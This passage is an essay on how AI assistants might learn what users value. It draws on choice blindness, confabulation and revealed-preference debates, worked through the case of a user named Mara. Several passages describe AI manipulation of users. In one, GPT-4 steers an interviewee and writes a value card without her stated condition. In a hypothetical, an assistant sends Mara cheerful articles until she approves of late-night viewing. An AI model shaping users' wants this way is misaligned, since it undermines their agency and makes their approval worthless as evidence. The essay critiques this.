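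A Compass user expresses a want that has survived some reflection. The system doesn't collect her reasons for wanting more of a topic, so it can't determine whether she thinks she has reason to watch it. Barua and colleagues also noticed that people mostly named topics and seldom addressed patterns of use, such as compulsive viewing. This would be a serious limitation for Mara, who may have nothing against cooking clips at lunchtime but objects to watching them at half past midnight. A list of topics can't easily express that objection.

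### Being wrong about what caused a choice

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts one of their experiments, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and they instead cited differences they thought they had seen. Psychologists call this kind of invented explanation, given in good faith, *confabulation*.

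This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know what caused a choice, but less so for one who wants to know what the person takes to be a reason. Suppose a woman said she chose her pair of stockings for its finer knit. She was wrong about the knit and probably about what caused her choice, but she may have been right that she sees a finer knit as a reason to choose a pair. Similarly, Mara might blame a hard day for her late viewing when the cause was a notification, and still be right that she sees having to get up at seven as a reason to stop.

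*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) looks at first like strong evidence against asking people what they value. The researchers asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine that they were project managers at a technology company. The study used 16 email scenarios, covering every combination of urgent or not, laborious or quick to answer, more or less important sender, and routine or novel request. Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios, chose the email in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft, and explained the choice. At the end, they ranked the four features by importance.

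The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 750 choices and checked how each feature correlated with the scores of the 16 emails. Effort had the strongest correlation, at 0.597, and urgency's was about zero, even though participants ranked urgency first. A rule that weighted the features by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from behaviour. Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from what users do rather than what they say.

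The gap is smaller than this makes it sound. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so the two were almost tied. The difference between the behavioural rule and the rule based on rankings is about 27 choices in 750, and the researchers seem to have tested the behavioural rule on the same choices that supplied its weights. The explanations people gave when choosing also fitted their behaviour fairly well. Urgency was the most common single theme, at 20%, but 15% of explanations mentioned that an email was complex to write and 13% that it was too simple to need AI, so effort, whether high or low, came up more often. Urgency was far ahead only in the survey at the end, where 66% mentioned it and 32% mentioned effort.

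More importantly, the final survey asked how important each feature was to whether an email is "worth drafting", not what had caused people's choices. Someone could take that as a question about which emails most deserve a prompt and careful answer, and urgency would be a sensible reply. Even a participant who understood it as a question about AI help might have been stating what she thinks *should* decide the matter. If she judges that a tight deadline is a good reason to get help, but in practice hands over whatever looks tedious, she has reported her values correctly and her behaviour departs from them, as Mara's does.

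Lai and colleagues suggest instead that people would rather cite deadlines than admit to avoiding work. If so, some participants did think effort was a reason to get help but were embarrassed to say so, and the rankings misrepresent what they value. The published results do not show which explanation is right. A researcher could learn more by asking about each feature separately, for example, "Does the fact that an email would take an hour to write count in favour of getting help with it?"

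But the distinction between causes and reasons cannot explain every mismatch. Street holds that normative judgments motivate by their nature. A strong urge explains why Mara's judgment about sleep has so little effect at night, but choosing between imaginary emails involves no comparable urge. If people really judge that urgency is a reason to get help, we would expect that judgment to affect at least some of the 750 choices, where they had nothing to lose. Perhaps urgency moved people in opposite directions: some wanted a quick draft, while others feared they would have no time to check it. Participants seemed to want help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent novel ones, although the interaction was not statistically significant. Without some such explanation, the more often a reason someone professes makes no difference to their choices when nothing opposes it, the less we should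 believe that they accept it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

*Choice blindness* poses a harder problem. In the original experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in markers such as certainty, specificity and emotion, so a listener could not easily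 have told them apart.

Wu repeated the trick with 50 people who were comparing AI answers. After each choice, participants saw the chosen answer on a new page and were asked to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One of them picked the explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that mentioned Venus over one that called Lucifer a planet. When the justification page showed the rejected explanation, the participant defended it as "specific and accurate".

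Somebody who cites a feature of the wrong face can't be reporting what she took to be a reason when she chose, because the face she chose didn't have that feature. The distinction between causes and reasons is therefore a weaker defense of self-reports here than it was with the stockings, but it still offers some. The participant in the Lucifer example may have valued accuracy throughout and made up only how that standard applied to a text that someone had told them they liked. If asked what makes an answer good, they might have said "accuracy" both before and after the swap.

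That reading won't cover every case. Wu describes earlier experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's stated moral attitudes. Participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some defended the opposite of what they had just said. A person who argues for a policy and then against it is not misapplying a standard she still holds, unless that standard is general enough to support both sides.

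Participants may have noticed more swaps than they reported. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) pointed out that earlier experimenters had counted a swap as undetected whenever the participant said nothing. They ran two computerised versions of the experiment, with 64 people in all, and measured participants' pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not participants reported the swap, and participants later admitted to noticing swaps they had not reported. They also detected swaps between very different pictures much more easily. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice a swap but hesitate to say so, perhaps because they assume they pressed the wrong key or don't want to contradict the experimenter.

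Wu replies that silent detection makes no difference to a company collecting ratings, since the dataset will contain the wrong answer either way. But it matters to the question of what people value. If participants knew that the choice wasn't theirs and explained it anyway, they were being polite, and their explanations aren't evidence that people invent their values, or of what the participants themselves value. Some justifications in Wu's experiment support the milder view, because they fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen even though the other one was on the screen.

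Grassi and colleagues' results suggest that choice blindness is worst when the options are alike. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so they may have had hardly any preference between the options in many pairs. It is less clear that people notice more swaps when a choice matters to them personally, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no such effect in young people. Still, Mara has thought about her sleep on many mornings and has acted on her conclusion twice. If an interviewer told her that she had called late nights a drawback worth accepting, she would probably object. Nobody seems to have tested swaps on judgments of that kind, though, and the experiments on moral attitudes are a reason for caution.

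### Answers that come from the interviewer

Explaining a choice can also change what a person thinks. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to prefer the swapped option within seconds of receiving it. On Street's theory, if a participant now sincerely takes the swapped face's smile to count in its favour, that judgment is part of her standpoint however it began, although it is unlikely to have any depth.

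An AI interviewer can easily produce judgments of this kind by accident. Every system described above makes suggestions. Blair and colleagues found that their language model's guesses "actively shaped" how participants defined respect, and seven of the 21 participants in the apple game went back to judge the examples again. Compass users created 18 of their 80 topics directly from the feed, where the software proposes topics. In the moral graph, GPT-4 writes the stories that participants vote on, and writes them to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

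Late in the published interview about abortion, GPT-4 asked the participant whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She answered yes to both, in nearly the same words. GPT-4 then offered its card, which directed ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved it for Christians but objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a religion she regarded as false. GPT-4 assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the purpose of the study was to find values for a model that everyone would use. She finally accepted the card on the condition that it apply only to fellow Christians, but the card's text does not include that condition.

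Suggestions are not always harmful, since a good question can remind someone of a consideration she has accepted for years and would have been sorry to leave out. But a transcript may not show whether a suggestion reminded her of a judgment she already held or gave her a new one. Edelman and colleagues make this point about free-form dialogue, where it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from options they merely accepted. They raise it as an objection to values expressed as plain text, but it applies equally to their preferred method, in which the machine writes the card and the person approves it.

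For the same reason, high approval is weaker evidence than it seems. When GPT-4 judged that a participant's new card matched an existing one, the participant saw the existing card, which came from someone else's interview, and 95% felt that it represented them well. That may be because the matching worked, but Wu's participants also accepted most of the answers falsely attributed to them. Before relying on the 95%, we would want to know how many people would accept an unmatched card from someone else's interview.

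An accepted card also doesn't show how deep a judgment is. Mara could say with equal sincerity that she values being rested and that she values keeping her inbox tidy. The arrows in a moral graph do compare values, but a high score reflects agreement among many people about fictional characters and doesn't show which value Mara would give up last.

### What an interviewer should record about Mara

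These problems are a reason to keep several records separate, where existing systems tend to merge them. The table lists questions an interviewer could ask Mara, with invented answers.

| What to record | How to get it | Mara's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons she accepts | Ask what counts for and against watching tonight, before suggesting anything | Having to get up at seven counts against it, and nothing counts for it |
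| What she thinks caused her viewing | Ask separately what led her to open the app | She was bored and the phone was on her pillow |
| Whether the pull itself counts | Ask whether wanting the next clip gives her any reason to watch it | No |
| Whether she sees reason to take the means | Ask whether she has reason to leave the phone in the kitchen | Yes, though she would hate it |
| Depth | Ask what else she would have to rethink if being rested did not matter | How she does her job, and how she treats people in the morning |
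| Stability | Repeat the questions at midnight, at breakfast and a month later | At midnight one more clip seems worth it, and by breakfast it never does |
| Origin of each reason | Note who mentioned it first | She raised work, and the chatbot raised her long-term health |

The first two rows separate reasons from causes. Mara may be wrong about the pillow, and her viewing log can help check this, but the log cannot show that she is wrong to claim that having to get up at seven is a reason to stop. The fourth row adapts Street's Rome test. If Mara agreed that nothing but moving the phone would work, yet saw no reason at all to move it, an interviewer should doubt that she values being rested, however warmly she had spoken about it.

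The interviewer should also test whether suggestion shaped the answers. One way is to vary the hints at random. If the chatbot proposes long-term health to half of its users and enjoyment to the other half, and each half mostly adopts what it heard, the answers came largely from the chatbot. Another way is to use choice blindness as a check. The interviewer tells Mara in advance that the summary of her views may contain mistakes and that finding them is part of her task. This should remove most of the awkwardness that Grassi and colleagues suspect keeps people silent. The summary then includes one false item, such as that she mainly wants more sleep in order to look better. The interviewer can trust her approval of the other items more if she strikes out the false one, and less if she explains why looking better matters so much to her.

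Mara's answers at midnight and at breakfast conflict, and an interviewer should not average them. A judgment that she withdraws every morning is probably not deeply held. If after some months she began to defend her late-night viewing the next morning as well, and could say what it does for her, the interviewer would have evidence that her values had changed. Her viewing log could not have provided that evidence.

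## The case for staying with choices

An interviewer who goes beyond Mara's viewing log may learn what she values, but may also form a theory of her values that she would reject. Some economists and philosophers therefore want to rely on people's choices alone, or to depart from them only on very good evidence.

### Whether a rational agent hides behind people's choices

People's choices often depend on things they wouldn't consider relevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes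 and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

They object that it pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The same psychological theory can explain why Mars bars hold a hungry worker's attention and why they appeal less after lunch. Neither explanation requires a correct ranking of apples and Mars bars that the worker would have reached without interference.

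To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise has the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cream cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he violates no principle of reasoning by choosing the more prominent one, as Joe does. Joe would then have no hidden preference for fruit that an economist could recover by purifying his choices.

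This seems right about the cake, and it is a reason to be wary of any algorithm said to recover someone's true preferences by subtracting biases from her behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to Street's account of valuing, because Mara can judge at breakfast that she has reason to be rested without having a perfect reasoner inside her.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that economists' "latent" preferences could be attitudes a person would have under better conditions, or attitudes she actually has. If they are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what she cares about now. If they are actual, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgment. That is implausible in most cases, though Mara is an exception. Infante and colleagues also allow for exceptions, saying that a model with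 two interacting systems is perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

The critique does limit what a constructivist can infer from Mara's judgments. An assistant that tried to work out what else those judgments give her reason to do would sometimes find no answer, as with the cake and the fruit. It should not then make up a ranking for her.

Infante and colleagues discuss an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that illustrates the difference between correcting a preference and making one up. Savage considered two choices, between Gambles 1 and 2, and between Gambles 3 and 4. In each gamble, the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets comes up.

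| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, and on the other eleven tickets, choosing between Gambles 1 and 2 is the same as choosing between Gambles 3 and 4. His own axioms of rational choice therefore required him to prefer Gamble 3 if he preferred Gamble 1. He asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he would not, so he switched to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

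Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this line of reflection led Savage to the uniquely correct answer, or that it reveals the latent preferences of an ordinary person who chooses as he first did. A constructivist can accept both points. Savage had accepted the axioms, so by his own standards he had to give up one of his preferences. Someone who has never accepted the axioms, and whose other judgments don't commit him to them, has made no error by his own standards.

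*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification in a similar spirit. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This removes the need for an inner agent. Hausman's position is also milder than the critique may suggest. In their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

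As an alternative, Infante and colleagues suggest respecting people's choices without asking what lies behind them. Sugden's *opportunity criterion*, for example, counts a change as good for someone if she can choose everything she could before and something more. The criterion requires no theory of Mara's preferences, but it fits awkwardly with her behavior, because whenever she deleted the app she wanted fewer options. A defender could answer that the power to lock an app is itself an extra option, so a phone with a lock is better than one without. This is sensible, but it does not settle what an assistant should do when Mara has locked the app and asks for it back at midnight.

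### What revealed preference theory is for

Economists who define preferences by choices face the old objection that we can't infer what someone prefers without knowing what she believes. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste believing it is avocado cream. It would be a mistake to conclude that Sam prefers wasabi. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists have to take account of beliefs when they describe a person's options. Described this way, Sam's choice was to eat what she took to be avocado cream. But Thoma argues that once economists have done so, they can still use "preference" to mean only a pattern of choice among the options.

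According to Beck, Thoma sees three advantages in treating psychology as a black box. Economics stays distinct from psychology and neuroscience, its results do not depend on disputed theories of how people think, and it applies to agents who make decisions in very different ways. Beck replies that functionalism offers the same advantages. A functionalist treats a preference as a real mental state but identifies it by its causal role, such as its part in producing choices, and leaves open what inside the person fills that role.

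The designers of an AI assistant can leave this dispute to economists, because Thoma's thesis concerns only what "preference" means in economic models. As Beck points out, an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind. Mara's assistant is in the same position as the waiter. A theory of markets can usefully ignore people's reasons because it has to cover millions of people who choose for different ones, but an assistant with one user loses a great deal by ignoring them.

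One of Thoma's own examples shows what an assistant would lose by relying on choices alone. A woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. An economist can model her as consistent by treating "tea before a meeting" and "tea on a quiet day" as different options. An assistant that ordered her drinks could learn the same pattern after enough meetings. But if she told it that coffee made her nervous, it could also order tea before her first driving test.

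In her work on welfare, Thoma argues that a person's interests consist of underlying desires about the features of options, such as a desire for a snack to be tasty, healthy or cheap. She treats choices as evidence of how the person balances these desires, not as what constitutes the person's interests. Thoma would defer to a choice unless there is clear evidence that the person misunderstood her options, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat. When choices vary with context and no misunderstanding explains why, Thoma follows the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel in treating it as indeterminate which option is better for the person.

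Mara chooses clips over sleep at midnight but would choose the reverse at breakfast, and she understands both options. By this rule, it is indeterminate which is better for her. An observer who has only her choices should probably draw no further conclusion. But Thoma is cautious partly because evidence of mistakes is hard to get, "short of talking to the agent", and an assistant can talk to Mara. If she says that wanting the next clip gives her no reason to watch it, the assistant knows something that economists seldom know about the people they study. Thoma's caution therefore applies more strongly to a system that guesses Mara's values from her behaviour than to one that asks her.

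### Attraction without approval

Since Thoma bases interests on desires, she could count Mara's desire for amusement among Mara's interests even if Mara saw no reason to satisfy it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood argues more directly that desires matter in their own right. In "Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?" (2019), he distinguishes two senses of wanting. In one sense, people want to do whatever they are disposed to do voluntarily, including sitting through a dull meeting. In the other, they are *genuinely attracted* to something and find it appealing. Heathwood argues that only genuine attractions bear on welfare. On this view, a person can benefit from getting what attracts her even if she does not judge it worth having.

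Heathwood's view gives only limited support to a system that follows clicks, since people can choose things that do not attract them. If Mara keeps tapping after the clips have lost their appeal, her taps do not record genuine attractions. The view is a more serious challenge to relying on what people say they value.

One reason to stay with choices is that professed values can be untrustworthy. A man whose father despised idleness may love painting model ships, yet say after every evening at it that he should have done something useful. He may be repeating what his father used to say, he may think he deserves no pleasure, or he may tell himself he values hard work because it would be painful to admit that he hates his job. An assistant that hid his hobby websites because of what he said would be enforcing his father's opinion. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim was likewise better than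 his principles. In a simpler case, Infante and colleagues write that a two-year-old's wish for more chocolate than her parent allows "is not a mistake", because chocolate is pleasant and the wish makes sense given every reason she can understand.

Street's theory can accommodate much of this. A constructivist can count a desire whenever the person takes satisfying it, or the pleasure of doing so, as a reason, and most people treat pleasure as some reason to do most things. The painter may too. If he would tell an overworked friend to take up a hobby because it is fun, that judgment conflicts with his harsh verdict on his own evenings, and the harsh verdict may be the mistaken one. If he is only repeating his father's words, or deceiving himself, what he says does not express his judgment. In these cases the assistant has poor evidence about his values, but that is not a problem for the theory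 of valuing.

The punitive case is harder. Suppose the painter sincerely believes, after careful thought, that he deserves no pleasure, and none of his other judgments conflicts with this. Then on Street's theory he has no reason to paint for pleasure, but Heathwood can still say that painting would make his life better. Both can be right, because one claim is about reasons and the other is about welfare, but the assistant still has to decide whether to remind him about the new ship kit. This seems to be a real weakness of the constructivist view. Probably few people are so consistent in their severity, and an assistant that asked the painter what he would say to a friend might find that he isn't that consistent either.

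### Who decides which choices count

A company that dismisses some of Mara's choices as "mere desire" gains power over her. Infante and colleagues observe that a parent who limits a child's chocolate openly overrules the child, while economists who "nudge" people towards certain options say they are helping those people avoid mistakes. This description makes the policy-maker look less like a guardian. An AI company could similarly withhold what Mara asks for and call this respect for her values. If she protested, it could dismiss the protest as another desire.

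Thoma notes that it is paternalistic even to help people achieve their own ends when they would have chosen the wrong means. She wonders why someone who defers to people's mistaken views about what is good for them should not also defer to their mistaken views about how to get it.

Mara's assistant could follow any of three policies.

| Policy | What happens at half past midnight | What can go wrong |
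|---|---|---|
| Follow her clicks | The assistant queues the next clip | It serves a desire that she disowns, and the app's designers can make that desire stronger |
| Follow her professed values | It closes the app because she has said that she values sleep | It enforces things she said to sound respectable, and overrules her on nights when she has a good reason to stay up |
| Ask, and let her set the rule | It does what she arranged in advance | Her rule may be out of date, and the assistant's questions may have influenced it |

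Under the third policy, Mara might decide at breakfast that after eleven, except on Fridays, she must wait ten minutes before watching clips. Ben would set no rule and would get his clips. Allcott and colleagues found that many people will keep limits like Mara's for weeks without being paid to. The third policy differs from the second in that Mara also decides how far the assistant may act on the values she tells it about. People can value sleep without wanting software to enforce it.

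Defenders of choice could point out that setting a rule is itself a choice. Much of the policy's appeal is that the company can follow that choice without deciding which of Mara's desires are "mere" desires. But if she orders the assistant at midnight to cancel the rule, it has to give one of her choices authority over the other. On Street's theory, the rule should prevail if it comes from the deeper judgment, as it probably does, but the assistant can't be sure. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer a delay to a lock that Mara can't open, unless she has asked for the lock. If something has come up that she didn't foresee at breakfast, with a delay she has to wait only ten minutes.

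### Approval after the fact

Mara's assistant could also ask her later whether she was glad of what it did. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make later endorsement one of several conditions that an AI system should meet. They represent a person's preferences as a state, θ, which changes as she interacts with the system. Let τ stand for everything that happens up to time T, and θ_T for her preferences at that time. The condition is

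D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. It is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. The designers choose ε, the amount of dissatisfaction they will tolerate. A month of late nights that Mara regrets could fail this test even if she tapped eagerly throughout. The result depends on when T is, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. She might regret a late party the next morning but treasure the memory at sixty.

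A worse problem is that the system can produce the approval by which its designers judge it. One assistant might help Mara get to bed, and after several months she is glad. Another might send her cheerful articles about night owls and self-care until she regards late-night clips as the best part of her day, and she is glad too. Both could score zero for dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran similarly object that if we judge systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences, we cannot tell one that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

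They therefore add other conditions. One is that the system should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. This would forbid telling Mara that nobody needs more than five hours' sleep. Another limits how far her preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline policy. If gap(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the limits are

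gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(T) ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ at every t

Suppose we could rate how much Mara values late-night clips from 0 to 10, and that under the baseline the rating would stay at 2. If the second assistant raises the rating by one point a month, the gaps after four months are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. With B set at 6 and δ at 2, the assistant exceeds both limits. If it raises the rating by half a point a month, the gaps add up to only 5 and the largest is 2, so it passes. It would fail a five-month test, since the total would reach 7.5. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their condition as written limits the size of the gap.

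The baseline is harder to choose. If it is Mara's life with the video app and no assistant, then an assistant that weakened the app's hold on her could break the same limits as one that strengthened it, because the gap measures distance, not direction. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction, and they leave the choice of baseline open. They also discuss a stricter test by Carroll and colleagues, which a policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. They expect this test would often recommend doing nothing.

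Under constructivism, approval can count even if a system produced it. If the second assistant has really changed Mara's judgments, and her new judgments fit together, then on Street's theory she now has reason to watch. But before the change, she can judge whether she has reason to let a company change her that way, and she would presumably say no. So the assistant should ask her beforehand which kinds of influence she accepts. Afterwards, it should tell her what it did, and only then ask whether she approves. Her approval is better evidence if it survives this disclosure, although it might also survive if the system had changed her thoroughly enough.

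Asking beforehand is also limited, because people often cannot foresee what they will come to value. A woman who lets a friend take her to the opera for a year may end up loving what she once would have called a waste of an evening. She could agree in advance to the outings, but hardly to loving opera. So Mara's consent would have to cover how an assistant may influence her, not the values she ends up with.
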